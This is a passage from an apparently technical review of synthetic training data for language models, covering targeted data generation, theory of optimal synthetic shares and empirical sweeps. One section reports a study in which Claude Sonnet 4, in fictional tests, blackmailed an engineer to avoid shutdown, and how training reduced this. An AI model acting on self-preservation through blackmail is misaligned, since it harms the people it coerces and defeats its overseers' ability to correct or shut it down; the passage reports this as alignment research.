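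The two results concern different kinds of weakness. A shortcut leads the model to give wrong answers to certain sentence pairs, whereas a model that writes its own maths problems may rarely practise the skills it is weak at. Synthetic data could make those weak maths skills worse without changing the model's reliance on shortcuts.

### Aiming synthetic data at weaknesses

If generating data freely gives a model too much practice on its strengths, a developer can ask for problems that require its weak skills. Luo and colleagues do this with a method called KITE, which repeats the following steps in each round:

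1. DINA identifies skills with an estimated mastery below 30%, and the current model writes new problems that require them.
2. While writing, the model samples from altered probabilities that favour less likely tokens.
3. The model answers each of 2,000 new problems ten times. KITE measures how much the answers disagree and keeps 500 problems from the middle of the range.
4. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, checks and corrects the answers.
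5. The developer fine-tunes the original model again on the human data and all the synthetic data collected so far.

In step 2, a token with probability *p* and rank *r* (1 for the most likely token, 2 for the next) gets a new probability proportional to:

$$p\,r^{0.75}$$

If only three tokens were possible, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the new probabilities would be about 55%, 27% and 18%. This makes the problems less predictable.

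Step 3 tries to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. If the answers all agree, the problem is probably too easy, or else the model is consistently wrong. If they disagree wildly, it may be too hard to learn from. The score for disagreement is:

$$U=-\log\sum_{i,j}w_i w_j K_{ij}^2$$

*K*_ij is the similarity in meaning between answers *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1. The weights *w* add up to 1 and are larger for answers to which the model assigns a higher probability, so an answer that the model would rarely give has little influence. The score is 0 if every answer has the same meaning.

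This score scales similarity separately for each problem, using the median distance between that problem's answers. Ten close paraphrases can therefore score the same as ten unrelated answers if the distances within each group are equal.

Luo and colleagues compared KITE with other ways of generating data over five rounds. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks: GSM8K, competition maths (MATH), and two sets of harder academic questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA).

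| Model | Before training | Human data only | Human data plus Self-Instruct data | Human data plus KITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

On every model, adding Self-Instruct problems to the human data gave worse results than using the human data alone, while adding KITE problems gave better results. Both methods added 500 problems per round and used the same checker, so the difference must come from which problems they added. Targeting weaknesses contributed the most to KITE's results. Without it, Llama-3-8B scored only 43.2, slightly below its score before training. Without the altered sampling, it averaged 44.9, close to the full method's 45.2.

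The gains are small, and only those on GSM8K are consistently larger than the variation between training runs. Some of the improvement may also come from GPT-5 mini's corrections, although it corrected the Self-Instruct data too. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the skill profile after using KITE, so it is unclear whether the weak skills caught up or the strong ones improved further.

The training targeted these same four benchmarks, so a higher average on them doesn't show that the gains transfer. AIME and OlymMATH, two sets of harder competition problems that weren't used in training or to generate data, provide better evidence. Qwen-3-4B improved on both after training on KITE's maths data. This suggests that the model learned more than the style of the original benchmarks, though the transfer is still between maths tasks.

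### Fitting the test's own cases

Synthetic data can also raise a test score by covering the kind of case the test happens to use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which the target was a behaviour rather than an academic skill. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 worked towards a goal and came across an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. On average, it took such an action in 22% of runs.

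The most direct remedy was to train on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude behaved well. They also made a second version of this data, using instructions that led Claude to explain the ethical reasons for its choice. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to give such reasons without them.

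In a different dataset, which contained no scenarios of this kind, users described their own ethical dilemmas and Claude advised them. Claude wrote both the users' messages and the advice, then rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a written account of how Claude should behave.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
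| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Larger set of similar scenarios with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting | 3 million | 19% |

*All figures are approximate.*

Training on thousands of examples of the right action changed the model surprisingly little when the examples gave no reasons. Examples with the same kind of scenario were far more effective when they included reasons, and the advice dataset matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens.

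The datasets differed more clearly on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the test did not improve the audit results, and the model trained on advice did best. The larger set of scenarios also included reasons, so reasons alone probably don't explain the difference. The advice dataset covered situations unlike the test, which may have stopped the model from tying good behaviour to one kind of story.

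Training a model on cases like those in a test also makes a good score on that test much weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. The developer can then no longer rely on the test to find a problem that the training has not solved. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail on the test. But it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training data, although those models also differed in other ways.

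The format of the training data seems to have contributed to the original problem. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without software tools, while the test required the model to use them. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the chats, the model improved on the test slightly faster, even though it never needed the tools and the users' requests stayed the same.

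They also trained base models on synthetic documents before SFT, a step that resembles pretraining. A large set of documents about the constitution, with stories about AI systems that behave well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first trained on synthetic documents describing different rules for their behaviour. What a model learns from fine-tuning therefore depends partly on its earlier training data.

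These successes have not solved the general problem. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He works at the company behind *Teaching Claude Why* and was writing in December, seven months after it came out, so data that carries over as well as the advice did still seems to be the exception.

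### When gains carry over

Some synthetic data improves performance on other tasks as well as the target task. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, training Llama on its own answers to Python problems raised its score on that task and its average on four others by about three percent. Such a small gain on the other tasks mainly shows that training did not damage the model's other skills, which it can keep without learning anything that helps with them. For the same reason, text close to the model's own style may be good for avoiding losses but less useful for teaching something new. In the blackmail experiments, Claude's ordinary answers had much less effect than those it wrote with extra instructions.

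The question-and-answer pairs that weakened instruction-following provide stronger evidence of transfer. Chen and colleagues compared two shorter runs of continued pretraining, each with 40 billion tokens. One used only natural text, and the other included 2% synthetic pairs written from that text. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 25.5 to 28.7 in the first run and to 31.1 in the second, with gains in English and Chinese exams and in programming. Some of this may come from practice in answering questions, since the benchmarks also consist of questions. But in the main run, the improvement on MMLU only shrank from 9.2 points to 7.5 after both models had been fine-tuned to answer questions, so practice with the format probably doesn't explain all of it.

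The same dataset helped with one group of tasks and harmed performance on another. It covered general knowledge, maths and programming, which the exams test, but its simple pairs gave the model little practice in meeting several conditions at once. KITE's problems helped with harder competition maths because both require similar reasoning. The advice dataset looked nothing like the blackmail test, but both required the model to weigh a goal against the harm of pursuing it. In each case, gains carried over to tasks that needed skills the model had practised in training.

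Surface similarity was a poor guide to how well gains carried over to other tasks. The 85 million tokens of scenarios most resembled the test but improved behaviour elsewhere less than 3 million tokens of advice did. In the maths experiments by Jung and colleagues, changing the people in a problem improved performance on unfamiliar benchmarks much less than changing the problem itself.

The share of synthetic data does not distinguish the successes from the failures either. The question-and-answer pairs made up only 2% of the tokens in continued pretraining, yet instruction-following got worse. The advice dataset was entirely synthetic, and its benefits extended well beyond the situations it described. Those two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but in the blackmail experiments a model wrote all the data, so the synthetic share stayed the same when the advice was rewritten.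 The rate of misbehaviour still fell from 19% to 1%.

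## How much synthetic data is too much?

No share of synthetic data is safe for every fine-tuning set. The best share depends on how far the synthetic examples differ from what the developer wants, how many human examples there are, and whether the synthetic examples replace them or add to them. Theory and experiments support these conclusions, but their estimates of the best share differ widely.

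### Combining a small accurate source with a large biased one

Adding synthetic data has limited benefit even when estimating a single average. Suppose a researcher has 100 real measurements with a variance of 1. The expected squared error of their mean is 1/100, or 0.01. The researcher also uses a model to generate 10,000 synthetic measurements with the same variance, but these are too high by 0.1 on average. Random variation contributes only 0.0001 to the expected squared error of the synthetic mean, but the bias adds 0.1², or 0.01, and generating more measurements does not reduce it.

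If the synthetic mean gets weight *w* and the real mean gets the rest, the expected squared error is:

$$E(w) = (1-w)^2\times 0.01 + w^2\,(0.0001+0.01)$$

This is smallest at:

$$w^* = \frac{0.01}{0.01+0.0001+0.01}\approx 0.50$$

The synthetic measurements make up 99% of the data but should get only half the weight. The table compares the best weight with simple pooling, which weights all 10,100 measurements equally.

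| Bias of the synthetic data | Best weight on it | Error at the best weight | Error with simple pooling | Error with real data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.0090 | 0.0883 | 0.0100 |

Synthetic data always helps a little when it is given the best weight, but finding that weight requires knowing the bias. Pooling with a bias of 0.3 is nearly nine times worse than using no synthetic data.

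Ordinary SFT is closer to pooling, because every example or every token counts equally. The developer can then reduce the influence of synthetic data only by using less of it. For a total of *N* measurements, a synthetic share *s* and a bias *b*, the pooled error is:

$$E = \frac{1}{N} + s^2b^2$$

Adding synthetic measurements to a fixed number *n* of real ones reduces the first term and increases the second. The best share is:

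$$s^* = \frac{1}{2nb^2}$$

Suppose we estimate an average by pooling independent real and synthetic measurements, all with a variance of 1, but the synthetic ones are biased. The mean squared error is lowest when the synthetic share of the data is 1/(2nb²), where n is the number of real measurements and b is the bias. If this formula gives 1 or more, adding synthetic data always reduces the error. With 100 real measurements and a bias of 0.1, the best share is 50%. The error falls from 0.01 with no synthetic measurements to 0.0075 with 100, then rises to 0.0092 with 1,000 and 0.0099 with 10,000.

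| Real measurements | Best share, bias 0.05 | Best share, bias 0.1 | Best share, bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No limit | 50% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.06% |

If synthetic measurements instead replace real ones, so that *N* stays fixed, each replacement leaves the first term unchanged and increases the second. The best synthetic share is then zero, unless the synthetic data is less noisy than the real data, which is quite possible when the human answers contain mistakes.

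### Theories of the best ratio

*Strong Model Collapse* finds almost the same formula for linear regression, which predicts a number from *d* inputs:

$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

Here *n* is the total number of examples, σ² the noise in the labels, *p* the synthetic share of examples, and *c*² a measure of how wrong the synthetic labels are. The formula assumes that real and synthetic data have the same input distribution and differ only in the rule connecting inputs to labels. It also assumes that there are many more examples than inputs. With one input, the formula reduces to the pooled error above.

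If the synthetic share stays fixed while the dataset grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second does not change, so their sum levels off. *Strong Model Collapse* counts this plateau as collapse, however low it is. With a 1% share and both σ and *c* equal to 1, the plateau is 0.0001, and the first term stays above that until the dataset has 10,000 examples per input. A small share of poor synthetic data therefore matters mainly for very large datasets. When the same team pretrained small GPT-2 models on children's stories, synthetic stories slowed the improvement from extra data. They expected a plateau eventually but did not report reaching one.

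They also considered weighting the two sources. As the real data grows, the best weight on biased synthetic data tends to zero. In the worked example, 10,000 real measurements would reduce the best weight from 50% to about 1%.

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, ask how many synthetic examples go best with a given number of real ones. They analyse kernel regression, a way of fitting smooth curves, and pull the fitted curve towards the synthetic data generator as if it had supplied unlimited examples. They assume that both the true curve and the generator's curve are smooth. For very smooth curves, their result approaches:

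$$M^* \propto \left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\right)^{1/4}N^{3/4}$$

The best number of synthetic examples, *M*\*, increases with the noise in the real labels, σ², and decreases with the gap between the generator and the truth, *D*. When the number of real examples, *N*, is 16 times as large, *M*\* is only 8 times as large, so the best ratio of synthetic to real examples halves.

A second theorem covers a wider class of models, provided their outputs change gradually with their inputs and the real and synthetic distributions are not too far apart. If the two distributions are identical, the theorem favours training entirely on synthetic data.

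Shidani and colleagues tested the theory only on images. They trained a model on 100 real brain scans to outline lesions, and added between a quarter and eight times as much synthetic data. The error fell and then rose as they added more, and the curve was sharper when they made the synthetic scans noisier. They suggest adding up to twice as much synthetic as real data when the generator is good.

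The theory cannot yet replace this kind of test, because its result depends on how the data are scaled, which should not affect how much synthetic data a developer needs. Shidani and colleagues calculated a best ratio of 1.96 from the raw pixel values, close to the observed ratio of about 2, but they got 0.12 after rescaling the data to a variance of 1.

One extension of the theory, relevant to fine-tuning, covers cases where the available human data comes from the wrong domain, as when a company has old support emails but wants a chatbot. It gives more weight to synthetic data that is closer to the target than the human data is. In a test with real scans from a different provider, good synthetic scans of the target type helped a lot, while noisy ones helped less than extra real scans from that other provider.

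### Where the golden ratio comes from

Another line of theory gives a specific number, 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025; first released as *Golden Ratio Weighting Prevents Model Collapse*) studies a chain of models. In each round, the developer collects *n* new real examples, generates *m* synthetic ones from the previous model, and no longer has the older data.

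Take the estimation of an average again, with a variance of 1 and a weight *w* on the real data. After many rounds, the error *e* settles at the value that satisfies:

$$e = \frac{w^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\left(e+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

The synthetic mean inherits the previous model's error *e* and adds its own sampling error of 1/*m*. With *k* for the ratio *n*/*m*, the weight that makes *e* smallest is:

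$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{k^2+4k}-k}{2}$$

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data (*k* = 1), the best weight on the real data is 0.618, and the final error is 62% of what the newest real data alone would give. With ten synthetic examples for each real one, the best weight is 0.27, and the error is 27% of that baseline. Simple pooling at the same ten-to-one ratio would put a weight of 0.09 on the real data and give an error of 52% of the baseline. He et al. obtain the same formula, for large samples, in a broad family of regression models that includes logistic regression.

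Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, study linear models with more parameters than examples. If the model fits its training data exactly, the best share of real data again tends to 0.618. With ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, that share is at least one half. They also assume that fresh real labels arrive in every round.

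These results do not mean that a developer should make a fine-tuning set 62% human. Synthetic data helps in He and colleagues' chain because it carries information from old real data that the developer no longer has. They also assume a model of the right form, so the synthetic data inherits random errors but has no permanent bias. In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer still has the human data, there is only one round, and the teacher model has biases of its own. The figure of 0.618 is also a weight on the human data, and it equals the human share of examples only under special conditions.

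The three theories differ on large amounts of synthetic data because they rest on different assumptions about its errors. If the data has no permanent bias, adding more keeps helping as long as it is weighted correctly, but if the bias is fixed, the synthetic data loses its value as real data accumulates.

Gan and Liu (2025), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, divide the gap between synthetic data and the target task into two parts. The first is between the task and the teacher's raw output, and depends on how well the teacher suits the task. The second is between the raw output and the finished dataset, and depends on prompting and filtering. They prove that the two parts together set an upper limit on the error the finished dataset can cause in the student.

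The result explains why the same share of synthetic data can be harmless with one teacher and harmful with another, but it does not give a best ratio. It can also make good filtering look bad, because removing wrong answers brings the dataset closer to the task but increases the second gap by moving the dataset away from the teacher's raw output.

### Replacing human examples in eight datasets

The best-known evidence on the effect of the synthetic share comes from Ashok and May's experiments of October 2024. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on training sets of a fixed size, replacing different shares of the human data with synthetic data. They used four fact-checking datasets (FEVER, SciFact, WANLI and FACTIFY) and four question-answering datasets (CoQA, FairyTaleQA, QAConv and ROPES). To make the synthetic data, they gave GPT-3.5 each source text with three human-written examples, and it generated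 either a claim with a true-or-false label or a question with an answer.

They scored fact-checking by accuracy, and question answering by BLEU overlap with a human answer. The table shows the BLEU score for each proportion of synthetic examples.

| Dataset | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.1 | 38.7 | 46.4 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairyTaleQA | 39.3 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 39.7 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
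| QAConv | 35.1 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 67.2 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Differences of a few points between neighbouring columns mean little, since the CoQA score rose by almost eight points when the synthetic share went from 50% to 75%. But all four scores fell when the share went from 90% to 100%, by 4.6 to 26.3 points. The fact-checking datasets mostly showed the same pattern of small losses followed by a larger one.

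Ashok and May then looked more closely at the last few percent, using sets of 5,000 examples (500 for SciFact) and three runs for each share. These are the average BLEU scores for question answering:

| Dataset | No human examples | 125 human examples (2.5%) | 250 human examples (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 19.1 | 38.4 | 30.3 |
| FairyTaleQA | 28.4 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| QAConv | 35.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
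| ROPES | 59.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |

The first 125 human examples improved the score in all 12 pairs of runs, but the next 125 clearly helped on only one dataset. The improvement also appeared with other student models, with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as teachers, and in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian. The drop began at a different share in each language. Results were much less stable with only 1,000 training examples in total.

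This drop is sharper than the pooled formula predicts. In that formula, damage grows with the square of the synthetic share, so a 90% share should cause 81% of the damage done at 100%. On CoQA, FairyTaleQA and QAConv, it caused less than 15%. The comparison is rough because BLEU is not a squared error, but the gap is large.

A likely explanation is that a few human examples teach the student the conventions of a dataset. GPT-3.5 wrote longer questions and answers than people did, and all the test questions were in the human style. A student could learn from 125 human examples that such questions need short answers. On CoQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 36.2% to 13.6% when synthetic data rose from 90% to 100% of the training set. Ashok and May also used two looser tests, one for whether the answer contains the reference and one for whether the reference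 contains the answer. The score on one fell by about half, but the other stayed at 58.2%, so some of the drop in exact matches was probably due to the form of the answers.

Results on unfamiliar datasets support this explanation. When Ashok and May trained on two fact-checking datasets and tested on a third, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the synthetic share rose:

| Tested on | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
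|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 70.0 | 67.6 | 65.9 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| FEVER | 83.0 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 76.0 |
| SciFact | 71.8 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 64.4 |

A few human examples from the wrong dataset had no special effect, as we would expect if such examples help mainly by teaching a dataset's conventions. But human data was still better than synthetic data overall, by 5.6 to 7.4 points, so conventions cannot explain its whole advantage.

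### What 200 human examples are worth

Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples would give the same improvement as 200 human ones. They fitted a curve to the performance *y* of models trained on *x* synthetic examples:

$$y = a_0 + a_1\log x$$

They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new performance, and estimated how many extra synthetic examples would have matched it. On WANLI, the estimate was about 17,000.

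| Dataset | Mean estimate | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 17,671 | 16,905 |
| ROPES | 17,333 | 6,006 |
| FairyTaleQA | 281,951 | 36,901 |
| FEVER | 1,155 | 237 |

These figures are very uncertain. On a logarithmic curve, each equal gain in performance multiplies the amount of data required, so a small error in measuring the gain becomes a large error in the estimate. On FEVER, where performance had levelled off, a quarter of the estimates were −1,400 or lower, but an amount of data can't be negative. Ashok and May advise against taking the largest numbers literally.

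The WANLI figure is also an imperfect comparison of human and synthetic writing, because GPT-3 wrote WANLI's examples and people then revised and labelled them. The 200 "human" examples therefore show the value of human correction and labelling more than the value of human writing.

If 200 human examples are worth 17,000 synthetic ones, each human example is worth about 85 synthetic ones, and human annotation is cheaper as long as a human example costs less than 85 times as much as a synthetic one. Ashok and May put this break-even ratio at 73 but state it the wrong way round, writing that human data is more cost-effective if a synthetic example costs over 73 times as much as a human one. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues give, a human example costs between 65 and 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so either source could be the better value.

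The design favoured human data in some ways. The test questions came from the same human-written collections as the human training data, and nobody checked the synthetic labels and answers. The teachers also date from 2024 or earlier. A stronger teacher would probably make fewer mistakes, but its answers would not necessarily be the length expected in a dataset.

In another way, the design favoured synthetic data. GPT-3.5's three examples were drawn at random from the whole human training set, so even the "100% synthetic" sets depended on thousands of human examples. A developer with no human data would probably do worse.

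### Sweeps with other answers

In Brundage's veterinary records, the damage from replacement came earlier. The table shows leakage, the share of records with a missed identifying detail.

| Synthetic share of notes | Leakage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.64% |
| 50% | 4.16% |
| 75% | 4.69% |
| 90% | 5.34% |
| 95% | 5.45% |

Leakage had risen by nearly half when synthetic data made up 90% of the set, and it hardly changed between 90% and 95%. Brundage did not test a fully synthetic set, so performance could still drop at 100%, as it did in question answering.

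The gains from adding synthetic notes to a fixed set of real ones are also less certain than Brundage's main experiment suggests. Leakage fell by over a third in that experiment, but only from 3.81% to 3.49% when Brundage repeated the comparison with five random seeds, because the model trained on real notes alone did much better than before. With the number of training steps held constant, leakage was about the same at every share of synthetic notes. F1, which accounts for both missed details and false alarms, was highest at a 50% share (0.895, compared with 0.886 for repeated real notes and 0.865 at 90%).

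The kind of synthetic note affected leakage as much as the number did. With synthetic notes held at 75% of the data, leakage was 3.09% when every synthetic note contained an identifying detail and 3.47% when only a quarter did. This difference is slightly larger than the one between 0% and 90% synthetic data in the five-seed comparison.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, 2025) found that every increase in the synthetic share of pretraining data worsened average perplexity. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, mixing Dolma, a largely human-written collection, with Cosmopedia, which the model Mixtral generated. Average perplexity on 11 kinds of text rose from 21.0 with Dolma alone to 27.6 with the most synthetic mixture and 51.9 with Cosmopedia alone.

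Most of the damage again came from removing the last of the human text, and its size varied widely by subject. When the training data went from entirely human to entirely synthetic, perplexity rose from 10.8 to 17.3 on mathematical text and from 31 to 130 on European Parliament proceedings, presumably because Cosmopedia contains little that resembles a parliamentary record. On scientific papers, the smallest synthetic share slightly lowered perplexity, from 22.3 to 21.9. Choosing the synthetic texts with the most human-like word patterns did not close the gap between synthetic and human data.

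These results are for models learning language from scratch. A fine-tuned model has already been trained on human text, so it should need less of it during fine-tuning to keep the same abilities.

In *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared how their own human-curated instruction data and GPT-4 answers to the Alpaca prompts affected ten abilities, including biology, programming, creative writing and ethics. They fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 human-curated examples and up to 41,000 synthetic ones.

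Song and colleagues found that performance kept rising as they added human-curated data, but adding more synthetic data stopped helping and was useful for only some abilities. They also report a limit to the value of synthetic data when they combined it with human-curated data. Models trained on human-curated data also did better than those trained on synthetic data on three professional exams outside the training data.

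The human-curated and Alpaca examples differed in more than who wrote them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of authorship. The human-curated examples covered the ten tested abilities and came mostly from exams and similar sources, while the Alpaca prompts were general. Two reviewers also had to approve each human-curated example, and in one category they accepted only 23%. A synthetic set aimed at the same abilities and checked as strictly might have continued to help.

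### Why the best share varies

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between replacing human data with synthetic data and adding synthetic data to it. Replacing human examples discards information the developer already has, so it tends to do harm unless the synthetic examples are better. Adding synthetic examples can help even when each one is worse than the human examples. Zhu, Lin and colleagues found both effects in one study.

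The task matters because some tasks depend on details that only the human data contains. A teacher model that can solve school maths problems can produce correct answers without human examples, but it needs examples to match a particular clinic's date format or the length of a dataset's answers. This would explain why small amounts of human data helped so much in question answering, and why Wang, Manole and colleagues got better results from rewritten maths problems with new solutions than from the human originals.

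A better teacher or a good check reduces the bias. In the pooled formula, halving the bias quadruples the best synthetic share. In the eigenvalue experiment by Feng and colleagues, checking the answers turned a fully synthetic set from harmful to helpful without changing its synthetic share.

The best share of synthetic data also depends on what the developer measures. Schaffelder and Gatt's model trained on human answers was the best at predicting human text but the worst at refusing direct harmful requests. Ashok and May did not test general capability or output diversity, and neither did Brundage. Their results can show how much synthetic data a developer can use before performance on the target task suffers, but two shares that produce the same target score could reduce general capability or diversity by different amounts.

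### Fixed thresholds

Rules such as "70% human, 30% synthetic" therefore have no general basis, because they ignore both the bias and the number of real measurements. In the worked example, the best synthetic share ranges from under 0.1% to no limit as these two factors change.

*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two thresholds that look more precise. It reports that models stay stable with up to 20% synthetic data and deteriorate faster beyond 30%. Du, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, had these models write the synthetic examples, and deliberately did not filter them. The models make many mistakes in maths and programming, so for those subjects the experiment mostly shows what happens when a model trains on wrong answers.

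Errors in the paper are another reason not to rely on either threshold. The paper says that Shumailov and colleagues studied recursive training in image generation, although their best-known experiment used a language model. It describes Self-Instruct as using about 10% synthetic data and cites this as evidence that current practice is within its safe range, but GPT-3 wrote everything in that dataset except the seed tasks. It also reports about 180 training runs, but the conditions and repeats it lists multiply to 90.

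Far more than 30% of the answers in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data were synthetic, and the resulting model was capable, although its answers became much less varied.

Applying a threshold also requires each text to be clearly either human or synthetic. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested a method that runs a language model over human text, finds the tokens to which the model gives a probability of at least 99%, and resamples them. With plain sampling, nearly all the new tokens would be the same as the old ones. A dataset made this way could therefore count as entirely synthetic by number of documents, even though people wrote almost every word. In further pretraining on biomedical text, a one-billion-parameter model scored an average of 40.9 with the edited text, compared with 38.8 with the original.

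## How practitioners choose the smallest sufficient synthetic share

To find the smallest sufficient synthetic share, a developer first decides how well the model must do on the target task and how much general capability and diversity it may lose. The developer then trains models with different synthetic shares and chooses the smallest share that meets every requirement. Reports from 2025 and 2026 document most of these steps, but the developers they describe usually looked for the mixture with the best scores, so the full procedure is advice rather than established practice.

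### The procedure

1. Choose the lowest useful score on the target task, *T*_min.
2. Choose the largest acceptable loss of general capability, *g*, and the lowest acceptable diversity, *D*_min.
3. Generate the synthetic data without putting any test questions in the teacher's prompts.
4. Build training sets with the same total number of tokens but different synthetic shares.
5. Train several models on each set, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples.
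6. Average the results for each share *s* and choose:

$$s^* = \min\{\,s : T(s)\geq T_{\min},\ \ \Delta G(s)\geq -g,\ \ D(s)\geq D_{\min}\,\}$$

Here *T* is the target score, Δ*G* the change in general capability and *D* the diversity. Setting the limits first makes the developer less likely to relax one after seeing a good target score. Human answers can cause forgetting too, so the developer should also test the model as it was before fine-tuning.

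When the total number of training tokens is fixed, extra training cannot explain a gain, but each synthetic token replaces a natural one. A developer who plans to keep all the human data and add synthetic data needs a different series of models, in which the amount of synthetic data increases while the human data and the number of training steps stay constant.

For step 3, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives an example from pretraining. Its developers based synthetic questions on the training splits of public datasets, excluding the test splits. Adding this data raised the score on the GPQA science questions from 30.8 to 41.9. A developer can check whether such a gain is more than practice with the format by evaluating on at least one test from a dataset that the teacher never saw.

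Filtering afterwards is a weaker safeguard. *Olmo 3* reports removing training examples that contained at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences. *K2-Horizon* describes a similar search and acknowledges that it cannot find paraphrased or translated test questions. A teacher that has seen the test can easily write such paraphrases.

### A worked ladder

The numbers in this example are invented. The last column shows the average number of distinct answers a model gives when it answers each prompt five times.

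| Synthetic share of tokens | Target score | Change in general capability (points) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 61 | −0.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 66 | −0.3 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 68 | −0.9 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 69 | −2.4 | 2.3 |

Suppose the developer requires a target score of at least 65, a loss of at most 0.5 points in general capability, and at least 3.0 distinct answers. The 5% share misses the target score and the 20% share fails the other two requirements, so the developer chooses 10%. Going from 10% to 40% would raise the target score by three points and lower general capability by 2.1 points.

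If the product needed a score of 67, no share on this ladder would qualify. The developer would then have to improve the synthetic data, change the training method or accept a larger loss.

The choice of 10% also depends on how much scores vary between seeds. Suppose three runs with different seeds at that share scored 65, 66 and 67. The mean is 66, but the one-sided 95% lower limit is 64.3, so the true average could be below 65. With five runs and the same mean and standard deviation, the limit rises to 65.05, just above the required 65.

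Small general losses are harder to measure. Suppose two models take general tests with 5,000 questions in total, and on 5% of the questions one model is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 0.3 points, which is larger than the 0.2 points by which the 10% share stays inside its limit. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 50,000 questions, so a developer with smaller tests should set a looser limit.

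The most detailed published comparison of synthetic shares comes from pretraining. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* tested ten shares from 0 to 100% and chose the one with the lowest loss. For web text that a model had rewritten to a higher quality, the best share was about 30% at every scale. For text rewritten as questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small runs to 30% in large ones. For synthetic textbooks, it was often under 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The smallest sufficient share could be lower in each case, because practitioners may not need the lowest possible loss.

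### Fitting loss curves on small mixtures

Five shares with five seeds each require 25 training runs. A cheaper approach is to train on small mixtures, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict larger ones. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, did this for fine-tuning sets that combine several domains. They estimate the loss on domain *i* as:

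$$L_i \approx C_i\left(N_i + k_i M_i^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

*N*_i is the number of training tokens from that domain and *M*_i the number from all the others. The term with *k* and α converts the other tokens into an equivalent number from domain *i*. *E* is the loss that no amount of data removes, and *C* and β describe how the rest shrinks. An optimiser then finds the mixture with the lowest total loss for a given number of tokens.

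In their main example, they started with 660,000 tokens each of general instructions, maths and code, then changed one domain at a time to a third, half, double or triple that amount. This took 13 runs, none with more than 3.3 million tokens. They used the method to choose mixtures for budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens, and compared each with the best of 21 mixtures trained at the full budget. The chosen mixtures' perplexity was on average only 0.66% higher than that of the best mixture. The best mixture changed with the budget, so a developer should fit the curves for the amount of data the final model will use.

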